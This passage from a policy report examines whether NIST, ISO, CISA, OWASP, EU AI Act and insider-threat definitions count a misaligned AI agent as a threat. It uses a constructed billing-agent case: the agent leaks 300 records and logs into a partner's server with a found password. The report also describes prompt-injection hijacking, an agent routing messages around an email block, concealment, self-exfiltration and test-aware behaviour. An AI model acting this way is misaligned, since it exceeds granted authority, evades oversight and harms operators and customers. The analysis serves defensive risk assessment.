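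Controls like these could have helped in variant A. The company couldn't block all outside email, because its customers are outside the company. But it could have allowed the agent to send details from a customer's record only to the address on that record, which would have stopped the 300 records from reaching the outside body. However, an agent can do harm without sending anything, and a rule that checks destinations would not have stopped this one from reading the 12,000 records.

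Monitoring can catch some of what access decisions miss. The catalogue includes an optional control for detecting unusual use of an account, which NIST notes may reveal "rogue behavior by individuals" or an attack in progress. An agent's sudden jump from opening 200 records a night to opening 12,000 is easy to spot this way, unlike a single unwanted apology.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers have long known that a program can misuse authority it legitimately holds. The textbook case involves a compiler, a program that turns code into runnable software, on a shared computer. The compiler can write to a protected folder because it stores usage statistics there, and the same folder holds the billing records. A user without access to the folder runs the compiler and names the billing file as the destination for some of its output. The compiler then overwrites the billing records with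 that output.

This is the *confused deputy* problem. The compiler is the deputy. It has its own authority, takes requests from someone with less, and has no way to determine which authority applies to each request. In its least-privilege controls, NIST describes the underlying weakness, which is that software running with more privileges than its user may indirectly give that user privileges nobody assigned to them. The usual remedy is to check each request against the authority of whoever made it, which would have stopped the compiler from writing where the user couldn't.

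A hijacked agent is a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Suppose an email contains hidden text instructing the agent to forward the last ten invoices to a stranger. The stranger has no right to read the inbox or send from it, but the agent can do both. Engineers know that the agent should refuse any action that came from the stranger's text, but it is hard for a language model to tell reliably which actions did.

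The agent that sends an unrequested apology is different, because nobody with less authority has asked it for anything. Its only instruction came from the user, who is entitled to send mail from that account. The standard remedy judges the request by the user's authority, so it would wrongly allow the apology. It doesn't compare what the agent did with what the user asked for, which is the comparison needed here.

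When a stranger hijacks an AI agent, an investigator can call the event an attack without deciding what the agent itself was authorized to do, because the stranger lacked authorization on any definition. When the agent acts alone, the investigator has to answer that question first.

### Two readings of the word

If a user gives an agent a mail token so that it can summarise an inbox, and the agent uses the token to send an email, whether the sending was authorized depends on how authorization is defined. On the *control reading*, authorization is whatever the technical controls allow, so the sending was authorized if the mail server accepted the token for it. On the *grantor reading*, authorization is what the person or organisation that granted the access meant to allow. The user meant to allow only summarising, so the sending was unauthorized even though the server accepted it.

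A good deal of text supports the control reading. CNSS equates authorization with access privileges, and Shirey gives "permission" and "privilege" as synonyms. NIST lists "authorization" and "access control" as synonyms of each other, which nearly merges the right with the mechanism that checks it. NIST's control catalogue also describes harmful acts in terms that assume the access itself was authorized. Its control on separating duties addresses "abuse of authorized privileges", and another control deals with people who show "the intention to use authorized access to systems to cause harm". The second phrase would be contradictory if bad intent cancelled an authorization.

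Shirey's glossary gives the clearest support for the grantor reading. It defines an *inside attack* as one by an entity whose access is authorized but whose use of that access is "not approved by the party that granted the authorization". What counts there is the grantor's approval. Shirey also describes access control as protecting a resource from unauthorized use by an entity that may use it "in some other manner", which matches the ISO wording. (Shirey's general definition of an attack also requires an intentional act, so an agent's unapproved use doesn't automatically qualify as one.)

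NIST's access-enforcement control requires a system to enforce "approved authorizations", which somebody must already have approved. This wording also counts against the control reading. If authorization were only whatever the system allowed, every system would meet the requirement automatically, including one that a careless administrator had opened to the whole internet. Engineers call such a system misconfigured because its settings no longer match what someone approved.

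The passages about abusing authorized access are less of a problem for the grantor reading than they look, because "authorized" can describe the access in general rather than a particular use. A bank clerk may be authorized to look at customers' accounts but not to look at a neighbour's out of curiosity. If the clerk does so anyway, we would naturally call it an abuse of authorized access. Shirey's description of access control uses the word in both ways in one sentence, where an entity authorized to use a resource for one purpose may still use it in an unauthorized manner.

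The grantor reading also has a weakness: an operator embarrassed by its agent can claim afterward that it never meant to allow what happened. The standards mostly avoid this problem by referring to approvals and policies, which leave records, and seldom to wishes. They best fit a limited version of the reading, in which authorization is what the grantor approved, as far as its policies, instructions and records show. Authorization in this sense is separate from both permission and the operator's unexpressed wishes.

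The limited version gives sensible answers in the cases described earlier. Replit's agent was not authorized to delete Jason Lemkin's database, because Lemkin had told it to change nothing. The sign-ups to public services during AISI's test were unwelcome, but the case for calling them unauthorized is weak, because AISI apparently never put its limit on internet use in writing.

Under the control reading, everything the billing agent did in variant A of the constructed case was authorized. Under the grantor reading, the answer still depends on what the company wrote. If it wrote only "resolve billing tickets", the catalogue's references to assigned tasks and intended usage would help it argue that the task itself limited the approval. But by relying on those references, the company would also show that it had failed to apply least privilege.

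In variant B, the agent's access is hard to excuse even under the control reading. The partner's server accepted the password, but the partner had granted the privileges to the password's owner, not to the agent. The agent would be authorized only under a very strict version of the reading, in which any working password confers authorization, and that version would also authorize anyone who used a stolen password.

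These definitions do not bind courts. Judges applying the CFAA, the main US federal hacking law, have developed their own tests of authorization. The standards matter more directly to auditors and to companies whose contracts or security policies use the standards' terms.

### Controls that assume two people

Under *dual authorization*, also called two-person control, a system carries out a sensitive command only after two authorized people approve it. NIST recommends this to reduce insider threats, and suggests rotating the approvers so they are less likely to collude.

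An operator might want two agents to do this job, with one proposing to delete a database and the other approving it. That wouldn't meet the control as written, which calls for individuals. It might not achieve the control's purpose either. Two agents running on the same model share their training, so they may well make the same odd mistake at the same moment, which two employees are unlikely to do. Rotation adds little if each replacement is another copy of that model. The Hugging Face break-in gives some reason for worry, since many of OpenAI's agents joined it soon after reading other agents' messages. Agents built on different models would probably check each other better, but it is safer to treat a second agent's approval as an extra filter than as a replacement for a person's.

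Separation of duties adapts more easily to agents. It divides a job so that no one person can complete a harmful act alone, and it works for agents if the operator also divides their access. In variant A, one agent could read customer records and draft replies, and a second agent without database access could check each address and send the replies. The first agent could still read too much, but it couldn't send anything out by itself.

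Security specialists broadly agree that frameworks built around human users need improvement. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank what the field should do next. Permission frameworks for AI agents came third in importance, behind both a national strategy for deterring theft or sabotage of AI and better sharing of information about incidents. These frameworks would make permissions fine-grained, govern them by written policy and let auditors examine an agent's interactions with outside systems. Gekker and colleagues warn that traditional security measures and governance frameworks "may no longer suffice" for agents. They also consider cases where the agent itself is the threat.

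That ranking reflects the judgment of a fairly small group, and some of the people who wrote it up stand to gain from it. Gekker works for Irregular, the company whose test environments featured in several of the incidents described earlier, and another of the report's authors co-founded a start-up that sells tools for overseeing agents. They disclose both interests, and the think tank RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. NIST, which has no such product to sell, raised a similar concern in its January 2026 request for information, asking whether existing cybersecurity practices might in some ways be inappropriate for agents. It recommended no replacement for least privilege, which it noted some organisations already apply to agents.

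## Whether standards and rules count the agent among the threats to defend against

An organisation usually chooses its defences in advance, based on a *threat model*, a statement of who or what may harm a system and what they can do. If the threat model lists only criminals and broken hardware, nobody may be watching the organisation's own AI agent. Standards influence that list through their definitions of *attack* and *threat*. Some definitions require malice, which is hard to show in an AI agent, while others require only an unauthorized act or a harmful event.

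### Attacks with and without malice

NIST's online glossary gives four definitions of *attack* from different publications. Most of those publications use the CNSS definition, which covers "any kind of malicious activity" that attempts to collect, disrupt or destroy information or the resources of an information system. A related definition, of a cyber attack, depends on the attacker's purpose, such as disabling or maliciously controlling a computing environment. NIST's guide to industrial and other operational systems defines an attack without mentioning malice, as an attempt to gain unauthorized access or to compromise a system's integrity, availability or confidentiality. An older guide, on code that runs inside documents and web pages, doesn't require an attempt and counts any threat that materialises and affects a computing resource.

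The other widely used vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC 27000, the introductory standard in a family that companies use to certify how they manage security. ISO (2018) defines an attack as an attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, to gain unauthorized access to it, or to "make unauthorized use" of it. The definition doesn't mention malice. Read literally, it would count a company that shreds its own old files as an attacker, so it makes sense to read "unauthorized" as applying to every act on the list.

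A sixth edition cancels and replaces that one, according to ANSI, the US standards body. ISO (2026) describes the new edition, published in July, as an overview of concepts and no longer a terminology document. ISO27001security's *Slimline ISO/IEC 27000 published* reports that 65 definitions were removed and 12 remain. A contract that refers to an attack "as ISO defines it" should therefore name the edition.

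The definitions differ on whether the billing agent in the constructed case counts as a threat. In variant A, the agent emailed 300 customer records to an outside body, and in variant B it also entered a partner's server with a password it had found.

| Definition of attack | What it requires | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNSS, shared by several NIST guides | Malicious activity | No, without evidence of malice | No, without evidence of malice |
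| NIST, for operational systems | An attempt at unauthorized access or at compromising the system | Probably, if authorization means what the company approved | Yes |
| NIST, for code in documents and web pages | A threat that materialises and has an effect | Yes | Yes |
| ISO, 2018 edition | An attempt to expose an asset or use it without authorization, among other acts | Probably, if authorization means what the company approved | Yes |

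Under the malice test, the agent is not an attacker in either variant, since all the evidence suggests that it was trying to warn someone. The test based only on effects is too broad, because it would count a power cut as an attack. The definitions based on an unauthorized attempt are the most useful for agents. They require an "attempt", and an agent that writes and sends an email has made one in any sense that matters to a security team.

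It is even possible to have an attack without an attacker. CISA's *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from the US cybersecurity agency, defines an attack in the same way as NIST's guide to operational systems, with no mention of malice. But it defines an attacker as a party who acts "with malicious intent". Under those two entries, the billing agent in variant B carried out an attack and was not an attacker. The mismatch probably has a dull explanation, since CISA took the two definitions from different NIST publications. Still, it suits an incident team quite well. The team can call the event an attack and start responding without first settling what the agent meant to do. (CISA's *Explore Terms*, an online glossary, is stricter about an "active attack", which needs "an intentional threat source".)

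### Threats

A *threat* does not have to be malicious under either NIST's or ISO's definition, so a flood can be one. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation, other organisations or the nation through an information system. The harm must come through unauthorized access, destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or through denial of service. PJR, a certification company, paraphrases the ISO 27001 term as a potential cause of "an unwanted incident" that could harm an organisation by exploiting a vulnerability.

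The difference between "unauthorized" and "unwanted" matters more for an agent than for a burglar. In a letter to NIST, Anthropic (2026) gives the example of an agent that is barred from the human resources system but works out employees' salaries by combining budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. The agent is allowed to read all of these, so it is hard to identify the unauthorized disclosure that NIST's definition requires, unless the ban on the HR system also banned learning what was in it. But the incident is plainly unwanted, so the agent easily counts as a threat under the ISO definition. Because the ISO wording follows the operator's wishes most closely, an operator can claim after the event that an incident was unwanted, and the grantor reading of authorization is open to the same kind of claim.

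### Testing an agent against NIST's four threat sources

A risk assessment also has to identify where a threat comes from. NIST calls the person, event or failure that may cause harm a *threat source*. Its general definition covers both intentional exploitation of a vulnerability and a situation that "may accidentally exploit a vulnerability". A misaligned agent with more access than its work requires fits this definition whatever its motives, because excess access is a vulnerability in the company's controls.

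The problem begins with the guide's more detailed classification, which has four types of threat source. NIST wrote the descriptions of these types in 2012, long before anyone deployed agents built on language models.

| Threat source | NIST's description, in short | Does a misaligned agent fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Individuals, groups, organisations or states that seek to exploit an organisation's dependence on its computer resources | Its behaviour may fit, but it is none of these four kinds of actor |
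| Accidental | Mistakes that individuals make while carrying out their everyday responsibilities | No, though the person who configured it may |
| Structural | Equipment, environmental controls or software that fail through ageing, resource depletion or other circumstances beyond expected operating limits | It is software, but it may have worked as built |
| Environmental | Natural disasters and failures of critical infrastructure outside the organisation's control | No |

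The adversarial category does not cover an AI agent because its description names only people and groups of people. NIST's glossary likewise defines an *adversary* as an individual, group, organisation or government that conducts, or intends to conduct, detrimental activities. If NIST had written "entity", an agent that knowingly acted against its operator would qualify. The word "seek" in the category's description would still make it harder to include an agent that was only trying to finish its task.

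The accidental category describes part of what happened in many of the cases above. OpenAI's overly broad login for its package server, for example, was a human error made during ordinary work. But the category doesn't cover what the agents then did with the login. An assessor who stopped at the human error would also fail to ask what an agent is likely to do with the next such mistake.

That leaves the structural category, which includes "mission-specific" applications and is where most assessors would probably put an agent. The billing agent did exceed expected operating limits when it went from reading a few hundred records a night to reading 12,000. But the word "failures" is hard to apply, because the agent that deduced the salaries in Anthropic's example hadn't broken down. It had found a route that nobody spelled out, which is the kind of thing people buy agents to do.

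A company attacked by an agent can classify it more easily than the agent's operator can. When an intruder used stolen credentials on Hugging Face's systems, the company's staff could defend against it as an adversary without knowing whether it was a person. The gap in NIST's categories matters most to the operator, which has to assess its own agent.

### How the choice changes a risk assessment

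NIST's method has one form for adversarial threat sources and another for all other sources. For an adversary, the assessor rates capability, intent and targeting (how closely the adversary has singled out the organisation), and typically bases the likelihood of an event on those ratings. For any other source, the assessor rates only the range of effects, from a few minor resources to nearly all of them, and estimates likelihood from historical evidence, test data or similar information.

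Suppose the billing company uses the adversarial form to assess its agent before deploying it. Capability is easy to rate, because a current model with a database login and an email account can do a lot. Intent is harder, because NIST's scale has no level for a source that means no harm. Even the lowest of its five levels describes an adversary that "seeks to usurp, disrupt, or deface" the organisation's resources. An assessor who thinks the agent is well-meaning will presumably enter "very low", which will lower the estimated likelihood, although the agent can leak the same records whatever its intent.

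The other form understates the risk too, because a newly deployed agent has no history and replacing an agent's model makes much of its existing history unreliable. The form also doesn't record capability, so an agent that can write working exploits would get the same rating as one that can only fill in a spreadsheet if they had the same access.

NIST uses *threat shifting* for the way adversaries change their timing, target or method when they meet a safeguard. Unlike a failing disk, an agent may well look for another way when a safeguard blocks it, as OpenAI's did at the Australian statistics portal. Anthropic describes an agent with no access to email that passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Neither agent had to be hostile to do this. Nobody plans for threat shifting by disks, so a company that classes its agent with structural failures might block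 email without considering other ways the agent could send messages.

Filling in both forms is probably safest. NIST offers its classification as a starting point for organisations to adapt, and its guide accepts that several sources can cause the same event, as when a server goes offline because of an attack, an administrator's mistake or a power failure. The billing company could rate the agent's capability as it would an adversary's, record that it makes no finding about intent, and estimate likelihood by running the agent many times on realistic tickets. Part of the intent scale is still useful, because its levels partly reflect how much an adversary cares about avoiding detection, and a company can test whether an agent conceals its actions without deciding whether it is an enemy. Gemini 3.1 Pro's substitute data file, described earlier, would count as concealment whatever the model's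 motives.

### NIST's third category of risk

NIST came closer to treating the agent itself as a source of danger in its January 2026 request for information, which listed three categories of security risk from the models inside agents. The first is adversarial attack, for example through instructions hidden in a web page or through poisoned training data. The second is a model with a deliberately planted *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. The third is the uncompromised model mentioned earlier, which may do harm through specification gaming or by pursuing "misaligned objectives", for example. NIST therefore lists misaligned agents alongside attacked ones as a security risk, whereas many companies would have treated misalignment as a quality problem. However, NIST was only asking questions, and the request places no duty on anyone.

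Anthropic points out that the April 2024 draft of NIST's generative AI profile, a companion to its framework for managing AI risk, named misalignment and deceptive behaviour by AI systems as a risk, and that the final version dropped this language three months later.

Anthropic argues in its letter that NIST's guidance on securing AI assumes either an outside adversary or a person misusing the system on purpose. In its view, none of that guidance covers a working, uncompromised agent that stays within its permissions and still does harm. It goes through the documents one by one. NIST's guidance on misuse excludes accidental harm to public safety. Its guidance on secure development excludes deployment and operation. Its guidance on incident response gives seven examples of an incident, all of which begin with "an attacker", and defines an incident partly by the absence of "lawful authority",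 which an agent using its own login arguably has. (Whether such an event must be reported is a separate matter.)

The argument is right about the documents it lists but too sweeping as a description of NIST's work, because the guide to risk assessment has covered user errors and software failures since 2012. A narrower version still holds, since even those categories assume that something went wrong with a person or a machine. One of Anthropic's own examples shows that this assumption can be hard to apply. A user tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person, and the agent deletes both sets, but the user wanted to delete only the emails that were in both. The agent's reading fits the words perfectly well, so it would be odd to call the agent a threat and a bit odd to call it faulty.

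Anthropic wants a shared vocabulary for such cases rather than a sharp test to separate them. Its reason is that whether an action was resourceful or unwanted often depends on context the agent cannot see. As a developer, Anthropic has an interest in this position, since a company would like to be able to say that "nothing malfunctioned" in its product. But the validity of the examples doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives.

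### Inconsistency as a threat

Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) argues that even without being misaligned, an agent can threaten security merely by behaving differently each time it runs. It draws on a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with more than 500 benchmark runs, in which each agent attempted the same task five times. The study measured whether an agent succeeded on the same tasks each time, whether rewording a request changed the outcome, whether the agent could tell when it was about to fail, and how bad its failures were.

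The researchers give the example of an airline's customer service agent that approves three of five identical refund requests and refuses the other two. No one has attacked this agent, and it isn't pursuing an aim of its own. The researchers call the result a security vulnerability because the agent enforces the airline's policy unevenly.

That is a stretch if the only result is two annoyed customers, but it is much more persuasive once a customer learns to keep asking. In NIST's terms, the inconsistency is then a vulnerability, and the customer who exploits it is the threat source. If the agent's erratic behaviour instead leads it to delete a production database, nobody has exploited anything, and the agent is the source of the harm. The Princeton argument covers both situations, but a risk assessment should record them separately. They need different defences, since a limit on repeated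 requests would stop the customer but wouldn't protect the database.

The researchers found that reliability had improved only marginally in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily. Larger models were sometimes less consistent, apparently because they had more ways to approach a task. These models are now old, and current ones complete far longer tasks, so the measurements need repeating. The method of running each task repeatedly is still useful, because an operator that runs each task only once before deployment learns whether the agent can do it but very little about how the agent will behave over many runs.

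Princeton University researchers also say that NIST's control catalogue and AI risk framework address adversaries but don't fully cover reliability failures. They recommend borrowing from industries that treat internal failure as seriously as attack. One car safety standard, for example, covers cases where every component works as designed but the vehicle still does something dangerous. This closely resembles the case for which Anthropic found no category, so the missing vocabulary may already exist in safety engineering.

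Other replies identified different dangers. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for AI developers, noted that the models inside agents are often non-deterministic, so the same input can give different outputs. *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, took deceptive and shutdown-resisting behaviour as the baseline for security guidance. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, concentrated on detecting when an agent departs from its "authorized purpose" even though its credentials are valid and its permissions legitimate. An operator could adopt this approach without deciding between the other two, because a monitor can detect the departure whether it results from chance or deceit.

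### Extending the existing frameworks

In spring 2026, NIST published Riggs, Hamin and colleagues' *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*. It reports that commenters widely agreed that agents present novel security threats, that concern about these threats is holding back adoption, and that basic cybersecurity principles remain relevant but need adapting.

In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, written for the Technology Policy Institute, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) reviewed more than 80 substantive filings and found that the most common position was to extend existing frameworks. Amazon, Microsoft and several trade associations wanted NIST to add *profiles* or *overlays*, which adapt a general framework to a particular technology. The filers worried most about indirect prompt injection, which means hijacking an agent through material it reads. Existing definitions of an attack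 already cover this. Anthropic and Microsoft argued that the definition of an incident doesn't fit an authorized agent that causes harm.

Extending existing controls to agents is sensible. Least privilege, for example, needs more detail for agents but doesn't need to be reinvented. Extension will do less for classification if NIST adjusts the controls but leaves its list of threat sources unchanged, because an assessor would then have good instructions for restricting an agent but no category under which to record the reason. NIST could fix this with a small change by adding automated agents as a type of threat source, rated on capability and range of effects, with intent optional.

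Such wording can matter even to companies that haven't chosen to follow it. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect a voluntary NIST standard to become a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, and to be used in government purchasing and insurance. An operator that never assessed its own agent as a threat may then have to explain the omission to a court, a government buyer or an insurer.

### Catalogues of threats to AI systems

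Security teams often work from a catalogue of known threats instead of a definition. Most of the catalogues for AI originally focused on attackers, and some have moved further from that focus than others.

NIST's taxonomy of *adversarial machine learning*, the study of attacks on AI models, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Anthropic notes that the taxonomy expressly excludes failures caused by design flaws rather than by an adversary. It therefore doesn't cover an agent acting without an outside attacker. That scope is reasonable for a work on adversarial machine learning, but it gives operators little reason to conclude that such an agent poses no risk.

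MITRE ATLAS, a companion to the ATT&CK catalogue that covers attacks on AI systems, has a similar limit. It groups techniques by what an adversary is trying to achieve at each stage. An investigator can use it to describe the billing agent's actions, since sending data out through an agent's own tools looks much the same whoever wanted it sent. But every entry describes the technique as an adversary's, so the investigator would have to leave that part out.

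Of the catalogues discussed here, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, most clearly counts the agent among the threats. Its entry on tool misuse covers an agent that stays within its privileges but uses a legitimate tool in an unsafe or unintended way, and the causes it lists include misalignment and ambiguous instructions. Variant A fits that entry well. The last entry covers "rogue agents", which depart from their intended function or authorized scope. OWASP describes these agents as malicious or compromised, which seems to reintroduce malice, but the entry is mainly about the harmful behaviour once it has begun, not how an intruder may have started it.

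The European standards body ETSI addresses this threat less directly in EN 304 223, its baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. The threats it lists are mostly attacks, such as data poisoning, but it also requires organisations to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and to examine logs for unexpected behaviour as well as breaches. A company that met those requirements would have a fair chance of catching the billing agent, even though the standard doesn't present the agent as a threat.

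Chu suggests that so many catalogues have this gap because they sort threats by type of attack and treat each attack as an event, while misalignment that emerges in a model may never produce an identifiable one. Chu's own scheme adds a class for threats with no discrete payload (a planted instruction or file) for an investigator to find. Chu still calls the scheme a map of the "attack surface", so even a scheme meant to make room for misalignment keeps the older vocabulary.

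### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The main sentence of Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires *high-risk* AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. The rule protects the agent, which can hardly be a third party to itself, so a misaligned agent that acts alone falls outside that sentence. The Act's introductory recital on cybersecurity is narrower and refers to "malicious third parties". A recital can guide a court's reading of an article but can't replace the article's words, so a provider should also plan for unauthorized outsiders who mean no harm.

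Two provisions could still cover the agent's own behavior. Article 15(5) ends with a list of problems that technical measures must address where appropriate, including "model flaws" as well as poisoning and other attacks. A tendency to exceed instructions is arguably a model flaw, but the sentence is mostly about attacks, and a court might interpret the phrase accordingly. Article 15(4) fits better because it requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies within the system or its environment. This covers most of the Princeton researchers' concerns, though as a matter of robustness rather than cybersecurity.

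Article 15(4) and 15(5) apply only to high-risk systems, and the constructed billing agent may not be one. If a provider of a high-risk agent gives Article 15(5) to its security team and Article 15(4) to its quality engineers, it may find that neither group has considered an agent that competently and deliberately works around its restrictions.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats the model differently. Developers can use this voluntary code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, those classified under the Act as posing systemic risk. A developer that signs the chapter must set a *security goal* specifying the threat actors its security measures are meant to keep out. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other actors the developer expects.

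The insider threats in the Code's appendix on security measures include AI models that copy themselves out of the developer's systems or carry out sabotage. Most other frameworks reserve the term "insider threat" for people. The Code applies it to models without requiring anyone to prove that a model has intentions in the human sense.

The chapter's security measures, however, mainly protect the model, especially its *parameters*, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. They bind the developer, not the company that later deploys an agent built on the model. The developer of the billing agent's model might therefore have to treat that model as a possible insider in its own laboratory, but the Code would impose no such duty on the billing company, whose 40,000 customer records are at stake.

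### Planning as if the agent were an adversary

*AI control*, which researchers at Redwood Research set out in 2023, is the approach that most openly counts the agent as a threat. Security planners who use it assume that a capable model might work against its operator by trying to do harm and hide it, and then check whether the operator's safeguards would still keep the damage to an acceptable level.

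Counting the agent among the threats is a planning assumption, not a finding that any particular model is hostile. Banks similarly require two employees to open a vault without suspecting either of them. The assumption is useful because a plan that works only if a model's aims are good depends on something developers can't yet verify reliably.

Critics object that counting the agent as a threat treats mistakes as hostile acts. Most agent failures are probably closer to issuing inconsistent refunds or misreading an instruction about emails than to plotting. A company worried about a scheming agent may spend money on detecting deceit that would be better spent on writing clearer instructions and testing each task more than once. Calling the agent an adversary can also be convenient for the operator, because it draws attention away from whoever gave the agent unrestricted access to the customer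 database.

Defenders of treating the agent as an adversary reply that this assumption covers error too. An agent that cannot send customer records to strangers can't do so deliberately or by mistake, so the operator doesn't need to know which to expect. This is the best argument for the approach, and it holds for limits on what an agent can reach, but less so for other defences. Planning for an adversary doesn't make an agent consistently approve the same refund, for example, so the operator also needs reliability tests.

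But reliability tests depend on the agent behaving the same way in a test as it does at work. In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 behaved much better in the runs where it stated that it was in a test. An ordinary measure of consistency could miss such a difference, because an agent may behave consistently within the test. Someone planning for an adversary would at least think to look for it.

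Assuming the agent is hostile therefore makes most sense when deciding what it may reach and assessing what damage it could do there, while repeated testing is the better guide to how often it will go wrong. Neither the assumption nor the test results should be the basis for naming an incident afterwards. The billing company would have been right to plan for a hostile agent, but it would still need evidence from the logs and the agent's instructions before telling anyone that the agent had attacked it.

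## Applying insider-risk frameworks to an AI agent

A company that hesitates to call its own agent an attacker may prefer to call it an insider. Security teams use the term *insider risk* for the risk that someone with legitimate access does harm with it, deliberately or not. Employers have long faced this risk from staff, and an agent acting within its permissions looks much the same in an access log as an employee doing so. The label can affect which team investigates and which precautions people think the company should have taken.

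### Who counts as an insider

The main US government text is the National Insider Threat Policy of November 2012, which followed a 2011 presidential order. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* reprints both. The policy's definition of insider threat, quoted earlier, does not require malice, because it includes the phrase "wittingly or unwittingly". But the policy defines an insider as "any person with authorized access" to a US government resource, which excludes software. Agency heads can extend the policy's definition of an employee to others who act for the agency, but only to a "category of person".

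CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* covers any person who "has or had" authorized access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources, so a former employee is still an insider. The harm may be malicious, complacent or unintentional. The CERT center at Carnegie Mellon University, which studies insider cases, refers to an "individual" who has or had authorized access and misuses it "either maliciously or unintentionally" (*Insider Threat or Insider Risk*, 2020).

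US defence texts use similar language. Pistillo and colleagues report that a section of the 2017 defence authorization act and a Pentagon instruction refer to "a person", and that the rulebook for contractors with security clearances defines an insider as "personnel". DISA's *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2024 Insider Threat* (2024), a Pentagon training sheet, repeats the phrase "wittingly or unwittingly".

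Britain's National Protective Security Authority used to define an insider as a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. In May 2023 it widened this to any person who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. Its literature review had found that most definitions concerned access and left out malice.

At least one definition doesn't require the insider to be a person. IT Law Wiki quotes a definition that covers an "entity inside the security perimeter" that uses its authorized access in ways the grantor hasn't approved, which closely matches Shirey's description of an inside attack. Engineers writing about networks already used "entity", which is broad enough to include software, but officials writing about staff had no reason to look for such a broad word.

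| Definition | Must the insider be a person? | Must access be authorized? | Is malice needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national policy (2012) | Yes | Yes | No |
| CISA | Yes | Yes, now or in the past, though knowledge can be enough | No |
| CERT center | Yes, an "individual" | Yes, now or in the past | No |
| US defence texts | Yes, "a person" or "personnel" | Yes | No, according to the Pentagon's training sheet |
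| NPSA, since May 2023 | Yes | Yes, now or in the past, though knowledge can be enough | No |
| NPSA, before May 2023 | Yes | Yes | The person had to exploit the access or intend to |
| IT Law Wiki's "entity" definition | No | Yes | No, but the use must be unapproved |

The billing agent in the constructed case fails only the first test. In variant A, it had authorized access and caused harm with it, and its good intentions make no difference. In variant B, even if the definitions included software, the billing company would still see the agent as an insider that had gone further than it should, while the partner, which never gave it access, would see it as an outsider using a password it had found.

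Under the current definitions, an insider programme can still cover variant A because of what the employee who set up the agent did. CISA counts carelessness and honest mistakes as insider threats, and giving a billing agent unrestricted access to 40,000 records might be either. But this approach doesn't work if the employee followed all the company's rules. It also focuses the investigation on a person's mistake, when the company needs to know why the agent acted as it did as well.

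### Proposals to include AI agents

In their RUSI commentary, Martin and Mercer proposed replacing "person" with "entity". The result depends a good deal on which definition of "insider" is changed. In their longer paper, *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), they define an insider as a person who "betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". They object that under the newer definition from NPSA, whose predecessor agency Martin once ran, "literally everyone is an 'insider'".

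For agents, though, the broader definition is easier to use. It is hard to establish that software has betrayed anyone, and Martin and Mercer themselves doubt that language models have deceitful intent in the human sense. If "entity" replaced "person" in NPSA's definition, the billing agent would become an insider as soon as it received its database login, without anyone having to prove betrayal. But so would every backup script with a login. Adding "or AI agent" after "person" instead would avoid that.

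The fullest case for treating AI models as insiders comes from Pistillo and colleagues, who wrote in June 2026 for the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. They reduce insider risk to two elements: authorized access, and actions that can damage national security, whether intended or not. Models now have that access, since the US Department of War has put them on classified networks. The department's GenAI.mil platform also has more than 1.3 million users, whose agents may work with some of the department's most sensitive unclassified data.

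For the second element, Pistillo and colleagues use the memo to match behaviour seen in research to categories that insider programmes already use. Secretly reporting an employer to outsiders could be a leak, and a model copying itself out of a government system could be theft of property. A model's mistake could cause a "spill", the term for an accidental disclosure. They conclude that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from staff. They add that models might even be more dangerous, because agencies already watch their human staff but existing programmes may not cover models.

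They also caution that misbehaviour in controlled adversarial tests doesn't necessarily mean that models will behave this way once deployed. The intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the following month involved real victims, but they too came from tests, so the caveat still applies. "Functionally indistinguishable" also describes the harm better than its prevention. A leaked file does the same harm whether a clerk or an agent sends it, but what would stop the clerk may not stop the agent.

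In the Future of Life Institute's reply to NIST, Mallah focuses on detecting what he calls a "synthetic insider threat", an agent that pursues misaligned aims with legitimate access. Such an agent passes perimeter controls because its access is authorized, and it can gather data and credentials through steps that are each permitted. Because it doesn't socialize with colleagues, they won't notice it acting strangely. Mallah also argues that the skill an agent needs to navigate a complex organisation would, in principle, help it find gaps in the monitoring.

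He goes too far in saying that this agent would be "entirely invisible to conventional detection mechanisms". The billing agent's jump to 12,000 records in a night would show up in ordinary monitoring. His argument better fits an agent that reads forty extra records a night for most of a year.

### Official guidance in 2026

Official insider-threat guidance published in 2026 is still mostly about people. CISA updated its main insider threat guide on 9 September, and Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that the new material on AI covers its use "to manipulate or deceive". SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) points out that this material leaves out the risk from AI systems themselves. CISA also published advice in January on assembling an insider threat team, and Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance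 on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams* describes the insiders as individuals.

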